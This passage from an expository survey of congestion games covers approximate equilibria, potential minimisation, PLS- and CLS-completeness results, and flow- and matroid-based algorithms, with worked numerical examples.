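The bound on the minimiser's total cost is smaller in games with more structure. Kleer and Schäfer, extending a result of Fotakis (2010) on symmetric network games, prove such bounds for singleton games and for network games in which all players start from the same point. In these games the minimiser's total cost is at most 4/3 of the optimum for linear latencies and about 1.63 times the optimum for quadratic ones. For degree d the bound is about d/log d.

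In the 2006 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues found that some singleton games with linear latencies have equilibria with a lower potential than the optimum but a social cost more than 4/3 as high, so comparing potentials is not enough to prove a bound of 4/3. They proved that some equilibrium has a social cost at most 4/3 times the optimum's by starting from the optimum and always moving a player from the slowest resource that anyone wanted to leave. This bound is tight even with two players and two resources. If the latencies are x and (2 + ε)x, both players use the first resource at equilibrium, for a total cost of 4, while using one resource each would cost 3 + ε.

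### Cheaper outcomes if players tolerate a small loss

The price of stability falls if we accept approximate equilibria. For linear latencies, Christodoulou and colleagues modify the potential. Twice Rosenthal's potential is C(S) + L(S), and they reduce the weight on L(S), minimising

C(S) + ((2 − α)/α) · L(S)

for some α between 1 and 2. They prove that a state which minimises this sum is an α-approximate equilibrium. Its social cost is at most 2/α times the optimum, because L is never negative and never more than C. Adding a version of the Nash inequality lowers the factor to (√3 + 1)/(√3 + α − 1). At α = 1 that is 1.577 again, and at α = 1.1 it is about 1.49.

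At α = 2 the weight on L is zero and the sum is the social cost, so with linear latencies the optimum is always a 2-approximate equilibrium. When a driver leaves a road with latency ax + b and k users, the social cost falls by a(2k − 1) + b, which is at least her cost on that road. When she joins a road that had k users, the social cost rises by a(2k + 1) + b, which is at most twice her new cost there. No switch lowers the social cost at the optimum, so no driver can cut her own cost by more than a factor of 2. For polynomial latencies of degree d, Christodoulou and Gairing's group proved in 2018 that, for α up to d + 1, some α-approximate equilibrium costs at most (d + 1)/α times the optimum. At α = d + 1, the optimum itself is such an equilibrium.

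## Does a state of nearly minimal potential leave every player nearly content?

It does if "nearly content" means that no player can save more than a small amount. Write Φ_min for the lowest potential of any state, and suppose that Φ(S) ≤ Φ_min + ε. If a player u switches and the new state is S', then

c_u(S) − c_u(S') = Φ(S) − Φ(S') ≤ Φ(S) − Φ_min ≤ ε,

so S is an additive ε-equilibrium. The equality is Rosenthal's identity, and the next step holds because no state has a potential below Φ_min. The proof works for any latencies, including the falling ones of cost sharing.

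The converse is false, because every player can be nearly content in a state whose potential is not nearly minimal. When both drivers detour in the two-driver game, neither can lower their cost by switching alone, yet the potential is 4 and the minimum is 2. Small savings can also add up across players. Suppose each of ten drivers chooses between two roads that no one else can use, one of cost 1 and one of cost 2. If all ten take the slower road, no driver can save more than 1, but the potential is 10 above its minimum.

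### Why a small percentage of the potential can be a large share of one player's cost

Algorithms usually come within a percentage of the minimum, not within a fixed amount. Suppose that Φ(S) ≤ (1 + δ)Φ_min. The additive result then limits every player's saving to δΦ_min, which is at most δΦ(S). As a fraction of her own cost, player u can save at most

δ · Φ(S) / c_u(S).

This limit is useful only for a player whose cost is a sizeable share of the whole potential. In a state with potential 10,000 that is within 1% of the minimum, nobody can save more than 100. A player with cost 2,000 can save at most 5% and a player with cost 500 at most 20%, but the limit doesn't rule out a player with cost 80 saving her entire cost.

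A player can sometimes cut her cost by a large factor even when the potential is nearly minimal. This can happen in a game with two players who share no roads. The first player has only one road, which always costs 1,000. The second can choose between a road that always costs 1 and a road that always costs 100. If she takes the expensive one, the potential is 1,100, which is within 10% of the minimum of 1,001, but she could cut her cost from 100 to 1 by switching.

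Requiring the potential to be within a smaller percentage of its minimum would not help, because the first player's cost acts like a constant added to the potential. If the first player's road costs 1,000,000 instead, the potential is 1,000,100 against a minimum of 1,000,001. The gap is less than 0.01%, but the second player is exactly as badly off as before.

Nearly minimal potential gives a stronger guarantee for the players as a group than for any one of them. Each player can save at most δΦ(S) by switching alone, so the individual savings of all n players add up to at most nδΦ(S), which is at most nδ times the social cost. With ten players and δ = 0.001, the sum is at most 1% of the social cost, so the players who could each save more than 10% of their own cost bear at most a tenth of the total. Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues use a similar condition in *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal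 Solutions in Potential Games*, limiting the combined savings of the discontented players to a small share of the social cost. This is enough to bound the social cost, which is their aim, but a player with a short trip may still be able to save a large share of their own cost.

### Approximate local minima are easy to find and have the same defect

An equilibrium is a local minimum of the potential, so one might hope that an approximate local minimum is an approximate equilibrium. The usual definition, which comes from Orlin, Punnen and Schulz (2004), in *Approximate Local Search in Combinatorial Optimization*, applies to any problem where we look for a solution that no small change improves. In a congestion game the small changes are switches by one player, and S is a δ-local minimum if

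Φ(S) ≤ (1 + δ) · Φ(S') for every state S' that is one switch away.

Every state whose potential is within a factor 1 + δ of the global minimum is a δ-local minimum, but so are many other states, such as the one where both drivers detour. Orlin and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a δ-local minimum in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/δ, if we can search the neighbouring solutions efficiently.

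In the condition, a player's saving is measured relative to the potential of the whole game, whereas in an approximate equilibrium it is measured relative to that player's own cost. In the example with costs 1,000 and 100, the second player's switch lowers the potential from 1,100 to 1,001, so the state is a 0.1-local minimum, but it is not an α-approximate equilibrium for any α below 100.

If the first player's road costs K, the condition forces the second player off her expensive road only if δ < 99/(K + 1). We could choose δ that small, but the running time grows with 1/δ, and so with K, while the length of the input grows only with the number of digits in K. With a 30-digit K, the guarantee on the running time is too weak to be useful.

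Chien and Sinclair make the same distinction in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*. They also object that, even where the algorithm of Orlin and colleagues gives a good state, players could follow it only if they knew the potential of the whole game and held back from moves that lower it too little, which self-interested players have no reason to do.

The two-player example is easy to repair by hand, but a fast repair that works in general is unlikely. Skopalik and Vöcking (2008), in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria*, proved that finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable α > 1. PLS is a class of problems that ask for a local optimum, and a PLS-complete problem is as hard as any of them. So a fast method that turned approximate local minima into α-approximate equilibria in every congestion game would solve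 every problem in PLS quickly.

The defect also occurs in games that don't involve congestion, such as cut games. In a cut game, each player picks one of two sides and earns the total weight of her links to players on the other side. The potential is the total weight of the links that cross, and here the aim is to maximize it. Suppose a link of weight 1,000 joins one pair of players and a link of weight 1 joins another pair. If only the first pair is split, the potential is 1,000 out of a possible 1,001, but both players in the second pair earn nothing and either could earn 1 by switching. Caragiannis, Fanelli and Gravin (2014), in *Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria*, remark that the players' own moves quickly reach states of good total value in games like this, but that some player in such a state typically still has a strong incentive to move.

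### Symmetric games, where players can copy one another

The examples so far depend on a high-cost player who cannot use the other players' low-cost strategies. In a symmetric game, she can use all of them. If another player's cost were tiny, she could copy that player's strategy and greatly reduce her own cost, but a nearly minimal potential rules out such a large reduction. This argument works as long as the strategy's cost stays fairly low when she joins it.

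A latency function has α-bounded jumps if one more user multiplies the latency by at most α, that is, f_e(t + 1) ≤ α · f_e(t) for every t ≥ 1. (This α is separate from the α in an approximate equilibrium, so savings appear below as a fraction ε.) Linear latencies satisfy the condition with α = 2, and polynomials of degree d satisfy it with α = 2^d. Even the exponential latency α^t satisfies it. The condition excludes a resource with zero latency for one user and positive latency for two.

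Chien and Sinclair prove the copying lemma on the way to their main theorem. It applies to any two players i and j in a symmetric game with α-bounded jumps. Let s be a strategy that i uses now or could switch to, and let x be i's cost when using s. If j switches to s while every other player keeps their current strategy, j's cost is at most αx.

To prove it, take each resource e in s, and let n_e be its present number of users.

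- If i is on e now, she pays f_e(n_e) for it. Player j adds at most one user, so she pays at most f_e(n_e + 1), which is at most α · f_e(n_e).
- If i is not on e now, she would become user number n_e + 1 and pay f_e(n_e + 1). Player j would pay no more than that.

Adding up over the resources in s gives the lemma.

Now suppose that the game has n players and that S satisfies

Φ(S) ≤ (1 + ε/(2nα)) · Φ_min.

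Then no player can save more than a fraction ε of her cost, so S is a 1/(1 − ε)-approximate equilibrium.

1. Let h be the player with the highest cost. The social cost is at most n · c_h(S), and the potential never exceeds the social cost, so Φ(S) ≤ n · c_h(S). No switch by anyone saves more than ε/(2nα) · Φ(S), which is at most ε · c_h(S)/(2α). In particular, h cannot save more than half her cost.
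2. If h copied the present strategy of another player i, she would pay at most α · c_i(S). Since she cannot save more than half, α · c_i(S) ≥ c_h(S)/2. Every player's cost is therefore at least c_h(S)/(2α).
3. It follows that Φ(S) ≤ n · c_h(S) ≤ 2nα · c_i(S) for every player i. Her saving is at most ε/(2nα) · Φ(S), and so at most ε · c_i(S).

The proof compares S only with states one switch away, so the conclusion also holds if S is an ε/(2nα)-local minimum. So in symmetric games with bounded jumps, the algorithm of Orlin and colleagues does produce approximate equilibria, in polynomial time if α is not too large.

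The factor 2 is needed only in the short proof. Chien and Sinclair assume that no latency is zero and apply the copying lemma to the player who can save the largest fraction of her cost. They show that her cost is at least 1/α of the highest. Hence, whenever some player can save more than a fraction ε of her cost, some switch lowers the potential by more than a fraction ε/(nα). This is also why the players' own moves settle quickly in these games.

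The number of players matters more. For linear latencies and ε = 0.1, the condition requires a potential within 0.25% of the minimum with ten drivers, and within 0.0025% with a thousand. This dependence on n is unavoidable. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a road with constant latency 1 and a road with constant latency 2, and 99 take the faster one. The potential is 101, within 1% of the minimum of 100, but the remaining driver could halve her latency by switching.

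Symmetry without bounded jumps does not ensure that every player is nearly content, because any congestion game can be made symmetric by a trick that Chien and Sinclair take from Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar. Each player gets her own gate, a resource added to all her strategies, and every strategy is then opened to everyone. A gate has zero cost with one user and an enormous cost with two, so in any sensible state each gate has one user and the players face the same choices as before. If we apply this to the two players with costs 1,000 and 100, the potentials are still 1,100 and 1,001, and the player with cost 100 could still lower her cost to 1. The other player would like to copy her, but sharing her gate would have an enormous cost.

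We could restore bounded jumps by letting the gate cost D for one user and 2D for two, where D is large. This leaves the exact equilibria unchanged but, as Chien and Sinclair warn, changes the approximate ones. With D = 1,000,000, the second player pays 1,000,100 and could pay 1,000,001 by switching, so the state now counts as a 1.0001-approximate equilibrium. She can still save 99, but that is now a much smaller fraction of what she pays.

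### Potentials of groups

In a symmetric game, the copying lemma implies that all players' costs are within a factor of 2α of one another. Most games lack this property, but we can group players with similar costs and require the potential to be low within each group.

Let F be a group of players, and freeze everyone else's strategy. The members of F then play a congestion game among themselves. If t_e frozen players use resource e, the latency for x members of F is f_e(x + t_e). The subgame potential Φ_F is Rosenthal's potential of this smaller game:

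Φ_F(S) = sum over all resources e of [ f_e(t_e + 1) + f_e(t_e + 2) + ... + f_e(n_e(S)) ].

If the players arrive one at a time, outsiders first, Φ_F is the sum of the costs that the members of F incur on arrival. The outsiders' costs on arrival stay fixed while only members of F move. So when a member of F moves, Φ_F changes by the same amount as Φ, which is also the change in the mover's own cost.

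With non-negative latencies that never fall, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that

Φ_F(S) ≤ Φ(S) ≤ Φ_F(S) + Φ_rest(S),

where "rest" stands for all the players outside F. Both inequalities are easy to see from the order of arrival. If the rest arrive first, Φ(S) is the sum of their costs on arrival and Φ_F(S), and their costs are not negative, which gives the left-hand inequality. If the rest arrived last instead, they would meet at least as many users on every resource and so pay at least as much in total. That total is Φ_rest(S), which gives the right-hand one. When three drivers share a road with latency x and F consists of two of them, Φ_F is 2 + 3 = 5, Φ is 6 and Φ_rest is 3.

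If F is a single player u, she arrives after everyone else, and Φ_F(S) is simply her cost c_u(S). So if the potential of every group is at most ρ times the lowest value that the group could reach with everyone else frozen, then in particular no single player can cut her cost by more than a factor ρ, and S is a ρ-approximate equilibrium. In the two-player example, the potential of the whole game looks fine and one of the smaller groups gives the problem away:

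| Group | Its potential | Lowest value with the others frozen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players | 1,100 | 1,001 | 1.10 |
| First player alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Second player alone | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Checking every group is impractical because n players form 2^n − 1 of them, and the one-player groups alone only restate the definition of an approximate equilibrium. The useful groups are those of intermediate size whose members have similar costs. Suppose that no member of F has a cost more than r times any other member's. The group's potential is at most the sum of its members' costs, so it is at most r · |F| times the cost of any member, where |F| is the size of the group. If Φ_F(S) is within a factor 1 + ε/(r · |F|) of its lowest value, then no member can reduce her cost by more than a fraction ε. The result for symmetric games is the case where F contains every player and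 r = 2α.

### What a group's moves do to everyone else

Because the groups share roads, a move by one group can disturb players who had already settled. Caragiannis and colleagues bound this disturbance by the potential of the group that moves.

Let R be the group, and let its members make any number of improving moves, which lead from state S to state T. Player u is a bystander: she is outside R, and neither she nor any other outsider moves. Suppose that all latencies are polynomials of degree at most d with non-negative coefficients. Then

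- u's cost rises by at most Φ_R(S), and
- the cost that u would pay for any other strategy falls by at most 2^d · Φ_R(S).

First, u's own cost can rise only on resources that gained users. Only members of R moved, so each of these resources has at least one member of R on it in state T, and f_e(n_e(T)) is the last term of that resource's sum in Φ_R(T). The latencies of these resources therefore sum to at most Φ_R(T), so u's cost rose by at most that much. Improving moves only lower the group's potential, so Φ_R(T) ≤ Φ_R(S).

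An alternative strategy's cost can decrease only through resources that lost users, and at least one member of R used each of these in state S. If u had switched to such a resource e in state S, its latency would have been at most f_e(n_e(S) + 1) ≤ 2^d · f_e(n_e(S)). The latencies f_e(n_e(S)) of these resources again add up to at most Φ_R(S), so the cost decreases by at most 2^d · Φ_R(S).

For quadratic latencies the factor is 4, and an example shows that it cannot be much smaller. Suppose that u's alternative is a road with latency x², and that its only user is the one member of R. Then Φ_R(S) is 1, and u's latency on that road would be 4. If the member of R moves to a road where its latency is 0.5, u's latency on the alternative would be 1. This is a drop of 3, and the bound is 4.

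The limits in the lemma depend only on the group's potential at the start, however many moves the group makes.

Suppose that latencies are linear, a driver's cost is 1,000, her best alternative would cost 500, and a group of local drivers has a potential of 5. However many times the local drivers improve their routes, her cost will be at most 1,005 and her alternatives will cost at least 490. She could cut her cost by a factor of 2 before their moves, and by a factor of at most 2.06 afterwards.

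In general, suppose that u could not cut her cost by more than a factor p before the group moved. If Φ_R(S) is at most a fraction η of what her cheapest alternative costs after the moves, then she cannot cut her cost by more than a factor p + η(1 + 2^d · p) afterwards. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore design their algorithm to settle the players with high costs first and let those with low costs move later. But a group can have a large potential even if each player's cost is low. A thousand drivers on separate roads, each with a cost of 1, have a total potential of 1,000, so the lemma gives no useful bound for a bystander whose cost is 100. The algorithm must therefore ensure that each group has little potential left by the time the players before it have stopped moving.

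## How hard is it to find a minimum of the potential?

In a state of minimum potential, no group F can lower its own potential Φ_F, because Φ and Φ_F change by the same amount when a member of F moves. No algorithm can always find such a state quickly unless P = NP. If one could, it would give us an exact equilibrium, and we would have little need for approximate ones. Even a local minimum, which is enough for an exact equilibrium, seems too hard to compute in large games. But the global minimum is easy to compute in some important classes of games, and for linear latencies an algorithm can always get within a factor of about 1.5 of it.

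"Quickly" here means in polynomial time: the running time is at most a fixed power of the length of the game's description.

### Local minima and the class PLS

Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis defined the class PLS (polynomial local search) in 1988. The goal of a PLS problem is to find a solution with no better neighbour. It must be possible in polynomial time to produce a starting solution, to compute the value of any solution, and to either find a better neighbour of a given solution or establish that there is none.

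In a congestion game, the solutions are the states, the value is Φ, and a state's neighbours are the states one switch away. The third requirement holds if the game lists every player's strategies. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) points out that it also holds if we can efficiently determine whether a player can improve, as we can in a road network by computing shortest paths.

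A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every other problem in the class reduces to it. A reduction from A to B consists of two fast procedures. One turns any instance of A into an instance of B, and the other turns any local optimum of that B-instance into a local optimum of the A-instance. Few researchers believe that any PLS-complete problem has a fast algorithm, but the evidence is weaker than for NP-hard problems. Johnson and his co-authors showed that no problem in PLS can be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, and most researchers doubt that NP = co-NP.

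Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (2004) that finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete. They start from a problem in which each variable is true or false. Each clause is a triple of variables with a weight, and an assignment violates the clause if it gives all three variables the same value. The task is to find an assignment where changing any single variable would not lower the total weight of the violated clauses.

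In the corresponding game, each variable is a player with two strategies, "true" and "false". Each clause has a "true" resource and a "false" resource. A player who chooses "true" uses the "true" resource of every clause she belongs to, and likewise for "false". A resource costs nothing with one or two users and costs the clause's weight with three. Φ therefore equals the total weight of the violated clauses, so the equilibria are the local optima of the original problem.

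Suppose the clauses are {a, b, c} with weight 5 and {a, b, d} with weight 3, and that every player starts at "true". Then Φ is 8. Player c saves 5 by switching to "false". Player a can then save 3 by doing the same, which brings Φ to 0.

Exact equilibria remain hard to find when latencies are linear instead of jumping like this, even with two strategies per player and at most two users per resource. Finding an equilibrium of a cut game, where each player picks one of two sides, is the local max-cut problem, which Schäffer and Yannakakis proved PLS-complete in 1991. The cut game becomes a congestion game if each edge of weight w has one resource per side, with latency w·x. A player then pays w for each of her edges whichever side she picks, plus another w for each neighbour on her own side, so only the second part affects her choice. The potential is twice the total edge weight plus the weight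 of the edges that do not cross, so the equilibria are the locally maximal cuts.

In a network game, the strategies must also be paths. *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking, 2006) proves PLS-completeness for networks with linear latencies, whether or not the roads are one-way. The proof uses a triangular grid of roads. Route r runs along row r to the diagonal and then down column r, so any two routes cross in exactly one place. The two routes share a road there with latency w·x, which makes their players interact with strength w. High latencies elsewhere in the grid keep players off all other routes.

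### Approximate equilibria

In the max-cut game, a player whose edges have total weight W has a cost between W and 2W in every state. Every state is therefore a 2-approximate equilibrium, so the game is no evidence that approximate equilibria are hard to find. Skopalik and Vöcking proved that finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable α > 1, using a different and much longer construction. Scheder and Tantow found a short proof in 2025.

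Their game again has one player per variable, but it now uses the clauses of ordinary satisfiability, which an assignment satisfies if at least one entry holds. For instance, "x or y" fails only if both variables are false. Each clause is a resource, and a player uses the clauses that contain her variable but are not satisfied by its current value. A clause costs its weight if all its players use it, meaning that it is violated, and nothing otherwise.

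With arbitrary weights, an improving move may be too small to rule out an approximate equilibrium. Scheder and Tantow's example has the clauses "not y" with weight 8, "x" and "not x" with weight 2 each, and "x or y" with weight 1. If both variables are false, player x has cost 2 + 1 = 3, which switching would reduce to 2. The state is a 2-approximate equilibrium but not a local optimum.

They avoid this with lexicographic weights, where each clause outweighs all the lighter ones together. If the weights are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, only the heaviest clause that changes status decides whether a switch is an improvement. We can therefore replace the weights by powers of 1 + α without changing any comparison. Suppose a player makes an improving switch, and the heaviest clause to change has weight (1 + α)^j. Before the switch she paid at least that much. Afterwards she pays only for lighter clauses,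 and these add up to

1 + (1 + α) + ... + (1 + α)^(j−1) < (1 + α)^j / α.

Every improving move cuts the mover's cost by more than a factor α, so every α-approximate equilibrium is exact. For example, when α = 2 the clause weights are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and a player who satisfies the clause of weight 27 is left with a cost of at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13.

The remaining step, which takes up most of Scheder and Tantow's paper, is to show that the satisfiability problem is still hard with such special weights. They prove it PLS-complete for clauses with up to four entries. With two entries per clause the problem is easy, and a greedy method even finds the global optimum. It goes through the clauses from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one that is compatible with those already kept.

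The resulting games have only two strategies per player and at most four users per resource. They are still hard if the latencies are polynomials with non-negative coefficients, but only because the degree can grow with the game. With m clauses, Scheder and Tantow use the latency x^d with d at least 5m · ln(1 + α), so 100 clauses and α = 2 need a degree of about 550. For a fixed degree, polynomial-time algorithms find approximate equilibria, though with an approximation factor that depends on the degree.

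Those algorithms need the coefficients to be non-negative. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that for linear latencies with negative offsets, finding an α-approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete for every polynomial-time computable α > 1. In their construction, at most two players can use any resource, so only f(1) and f(2) matter, and a linear function can match any two values. For example, if a resource has latency 0 with one user and b with two, its latency function is bx − b, which is never negative when someone uses the resource. Negative offsets allow a second user to raise a latency by any factor, whereas with non-negative coefficients a second user can at most double it.

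Bounded jumps do not guarantee that players quickly reach an approximate equilibrium through their own moves. Skopalik and Vöcking constructed non-symmetric games with bounded jumps and a starting state from which every sequence of approximate improving moves to an approximate equilibrium is exponentially long. This contrasts with Chien and Sinclair's result for symmetric games. The construction only limits the players' moves from that state, so an algorithm that picks a better starting state may still be fast.

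Hard games may also be rare in practice. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) describes the hard instances as "fragile". If random noise perturbs the resource costs, the expected time to compute a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium is polynomial.

### Mixed equilibria and the class CLS

Players could also randomise. In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses among her strategies with certain probabilities, and no player can lower her expected cost by changing her probabilities. Every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one, so finding a mixed equilibrium is no harder than finding a pure one, and might be easier.

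Suppose two drivers choose between two parallel roads with latency x, and each tosses a fair coin. Each has an expected latency of 1.5 on either road, so this is a mixed equilibrium. The expected potential is 2.5, although the minimum is 2. Neither driver can lower the expected potential by changing her own probabilities, but the two could lower it together.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS (continuous local search) in 2011 for problems of this kind. A CLS problem has a continuous region of possible solutions, a continuous potential and a continuous rule for taking a step, and the task is to find a point where a step no longer lowers the potential appreciably. Fearnley, Goldberg, Hollender and Savani later proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD, the class that captures the difficulty of finding mixed equilibria in general games. A CLS-complete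 problem is therefore no harder than a PLS-complete one, but researchers expect it to be intractable too. Hubáček and Yogev have shown that CLS contains hard problems under cryptographic assumptions.

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2021) proved in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that finding a mixed equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete. Their construction relies on interactions among five players at a time, and its strategies are not paths in a network. In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (September 2026), Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan extended the result to network games in which every latency has the form ax and the roads form no cycles.

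Their proof starts from a problem already known to be CLS-complete, which is to find a point where slightly changing any one variable would not lower a quadratic function of variables between 0 and 1, to first order. If players interact only in pairs, the expected potential contains products of different players' probabilities but no squares, so the reduction must remove the squares from the quadratic function. Giving each variable z two copies, x and y, and replacing z² with xy is not enough, because the copies may disagree. For example, 2z² − 2z is lowest at z = 1/2, but 2xy − x − y is lowest when one copy is 1 and the other is 0.

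Anagnostides and colleagues therefore add control variables that allow two ways of reading off a solution.

- If some control variable ends up strictly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium conditions force the corresponding copies to agree, and their common value solves the original problem.
- If every control variable is 0 or 1, together they form a local optimum of a max-cut problem. The authors build this problem from the same quadratic function, restricted to a fine grid of points, so that its local optima also yield solutions.

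Every equilibrium falls under one of the two cases. The last step places the players in the triangular grid of Ackermann and colleagues, with two routes for each player. Some roads in the grid need a constant latency, which the form ax does not allow. The reduction fills each of these roads with many extra drivers who have no other route, so one more user barely changes the latency.

### Symmetric networks: the global minimum as a flow

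The global minimum is easy to compute if all drivers have the same start and destination and latencies never fall as traffic increases. Fabrikant and colleagues showed this in 2004 by turning the task into a minimum-cost flow problem, in which we send a given number of units through a network at the lowest total cost.

1. Replace each road e by n parallel copies, where n is the number of drivers. Each copy has room for one unit, and the copies cost f_e(1), f_e(2), ..., f_e(n).
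2. Find the cheapest way to send n units from the start to the destination. Standard algorithms do this in polynomial time, and when all capacities are whole numbers they return a solution that never splits a unit.
3. If k units use road e, they take its k cheapest copies. Because latencies never fall, these cost f_e(1) + ... + f_e(k), which is the road's term in Φ.
4. Split the flow into n paths and give one to each driver.

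The cost of the flow equals the potential of the resulting state. Conversely, every state gives a flow whose cost is its potential, so a minimum-cost flow gives a global minimum of the potential.

For example, suppose three drivers go from s to t through a network with two intermediate points, a and b. The roads from s to a and from b to t have latency x, the roads from s to b and from a to t have constant latency 2.5, and the road from a to b has latency 0. The copies of each road with latency x cost 1, 2 and 3. The minimum-cost flow sends one unit along each of the three routes, s–a–t, s–b–t and s–a–b–t. It uses the copies of cost 1 and 2 on both variable roads and one copy of each constant road, so the potential is 11. The driver on s–a–b–t has latency 4 and the other two have latency 4.5 each, and no driver can reduce their latency by switching. If all three took s–a–b–t, the potential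 would be 12.

In a symmetric network game, a central planner can find a minimum of the potential much more easily than the drivers can reach one through best responses. As Kleer and Schäfer point out, Ackermann and colleagues found such games in which every sequence of best responses from certain states to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

The method fails for falling latencies, because the minimum-cost flow would use the last copy of a road before the first. It also fails when drivers have different starts and destinations, because a unit of flow could go from one driver's start to another's destination. Ackermann and colleagues showed that the minimum is still easy to compute if the drivers have the same start but different destinations.

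### Beyond road networks

The flow method first finds how many users each resource should have, ignoring who they are, and then divides those numbers into strategies. Del Pia, Ferris and Michini (2017) extended this approach beyond networks to symmetric games whose strategies are the 0/1 solutions of a system of linear inequalities with a totally unimodular matrix, which is one where every square submatrix has determinant 0, 1 or −1. This condition guarantees that a linear program returns whole numbers of users and that we can divide them into valid strategies. Paths in a network and matchings between two groups both satisfy it.

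In a matroid game, players may have different strategies, but each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. A matroid is a structure whose largest permitted sets, called bases, obey an exchange rule: given two bases, any element found only in the first can be replaced by some element found only in the second to give another base. For example, the bases could be all pairs from four resources, or all spanning trees of a network. Ackermann and colleagues proved that in these games, players who make best-response moves reach an equilibrium after polynomially many moves. Matroids are essentially the only structure of the strategy sets that guarantees this.

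Players may reach an equilibrium that is not a global minimum of the potential. In an example by Bilò and colleagues, two players each choose two of four resources with latencies x, 4x, 2x and 2x. If one player takes the first two resources and the other takes the last two, neither can gain by switching, and the potential is 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 9. If both use the first resource and each also takes a different one of the last two, this is also an equilibrium, but the potential is 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. The method of Del Pia and his co-authors finds the second state.

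Kleer and Schäfer identified two properties that make the approach work in general. Box-total dual integrality ensures that the optimal numbers of users are whole even when we put whole-number limits on each resource. The integer decomposition property ensures that we can divide whole numbers of users into one strategy per player.

The second property often fails. Suppose player 1 can use {a, b} or {c, d}, player 2 can use {a, c} or {b, d}, and all latencies are x. If both players could split themselves evenly between their strategies, every resource would have a load of 1 and the potential would be 4. But each strategy of player 1 shares a resource with each strategy of player 2, so every actual state has potential 5. Kleer and Schäfer note that networks where players have different starts and destinations lack this property, which fits with the PLS-completeness of these games.

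For symmetric network games and symmetric matroid games, *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) also gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding pure perfect equilibria, a more demanding kind of equilibrium that remains reasonable when players make rare mistakes.

### Where the global minimum becomes NP-hard

Bilò and colleagues classify games by the largest number of resources in any strategy, which they call the size of the game. For latencies that never fall, with n players and m resources, the difficulty of finding the global minimum is as follows:

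| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players have the same strategies | about nm steps | about n³m³ steps | NP-hard |
| Strategies may differ | about n³m³ steps | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The pattern is easier to understand if we treat each resource as a row of n places with costs f(1), f(2) and so on, as in the example of the ten travellers. If each strategy uses one resource and all players have the same strategies, the players can arrive one at a time and take the lowest-cost place left. If players have different single-resource strategies, we have to match players with places, and fast algorithms exist for matching two kinds of things. A symmetric game of size 2 is also a matching problem, because each strategy pairs a place on one resource with a place on another, and it doesn't matter which player gets which pair.

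Finding the minimum is NP-hard in non-symmetric games of size 2, because it can require matching each player with two places, and three-way matching is NP-complete. Suppose there are q drivers, q vans and q delivery rounds, and each driver accepts only certain combinations of van and round. Let every van and every round have latency x. If each driver gets her own van and round, the potential is 2q, and any sharing raises it. An algorithm that finds the minimum therefore also determines whether an assignment without sharing exists. Symmetric games of size 3 with latency x are hard for a similar reason, since each strategy combines three places.

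Bilò and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find just any equilibrium in non-symmetric games of size 2 and symmetric games of size 3.

### Getting within a factor of the minimum

If latencies can jump, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a fixed factor ρ of the minimum potential unless P = NP. Let each van and each round have latency 1 with one user and a huge latency M with two or more. The minimum potential is then 2q if a perfect assignment exists and more than M otherwise. Once M is large enough, such an algorithm would decide whether a perfect assignment exists, which is NP-hard.

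For polynomial latencies Bilò and colleagues give an approximation algorithm. They turn the potential into the social cost of an altered game, in which each latency f is replaced by its running average

g(x) = (f(1) + f(2) + ... + f(x)) / x.

The k users of a resource now have a total cost of k · g(k) = f(1) + ... + f(k), which is the resource's term in the potential Φ of the original game. So the social cost of the altered game equals Φ in every state. For example, if the latency is f(x) = x, the average is g(x) = (x + 1)/2, and three users who share a road each have a cost of 2, for a total of 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.

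We can therefore minimise the potential with any method for minimising social cost. Dario Paccagnan and Martin Gairing's algorithm does this by using taxes on the resources to steer the players. It requires that each additional user of a resource add at least as much to the total cost as the one before. The altered game always meets this condition, because the k-th user adds f(k).

The factor that Paccagnan and Gairing guarantee is the largest ratio, over all y and all permitted latencies, of a resource's expected cost when its number of users follows a Poisson distribution with mean y to its cost with exactly y users. The Poisson distribution describes the number of users when many players each choose the resource independently with a small probability.

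For polynomials the worst case is y = 1. A Poisson variable P with mean 1 has E[P] = 1 and E[P²] = 2. For latency x, the social cost of a resource with P users is P², so its expected value is 2, against 1 for exactly one user. The potential is P(P + 1)/2, whose expected value is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, again against 1. With higher degrees the two factors grow further apart:

| Latencies | Factor for the potential | Factor for the social cost |
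|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.5 | 2 |
| Quadratic | 2.84 | 5 |
| Cubic | 6.75 | 15 |

The quadratic factor for the potential is exactly 17/6, which Bilò and colleagues round up. The algorithm can get arbitrarily close to these factors, and getting below them is NP-hard. The ratio is large only for resources with few users. For latency x, the potential's ratio is (y + 2)/(y + 1), which falls to about 1.09 at y = 10.

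The resulting state need not be an equilibrium. Bilò and colleagues suggest letting the players make their own moves from there, which can only lower the potential further but may take exponentially long to finish. Even when the potential is within a factor of 1.5 of the minimum, one player may still be able to save a lot by switching, because that saving can be small relative to the total potential.

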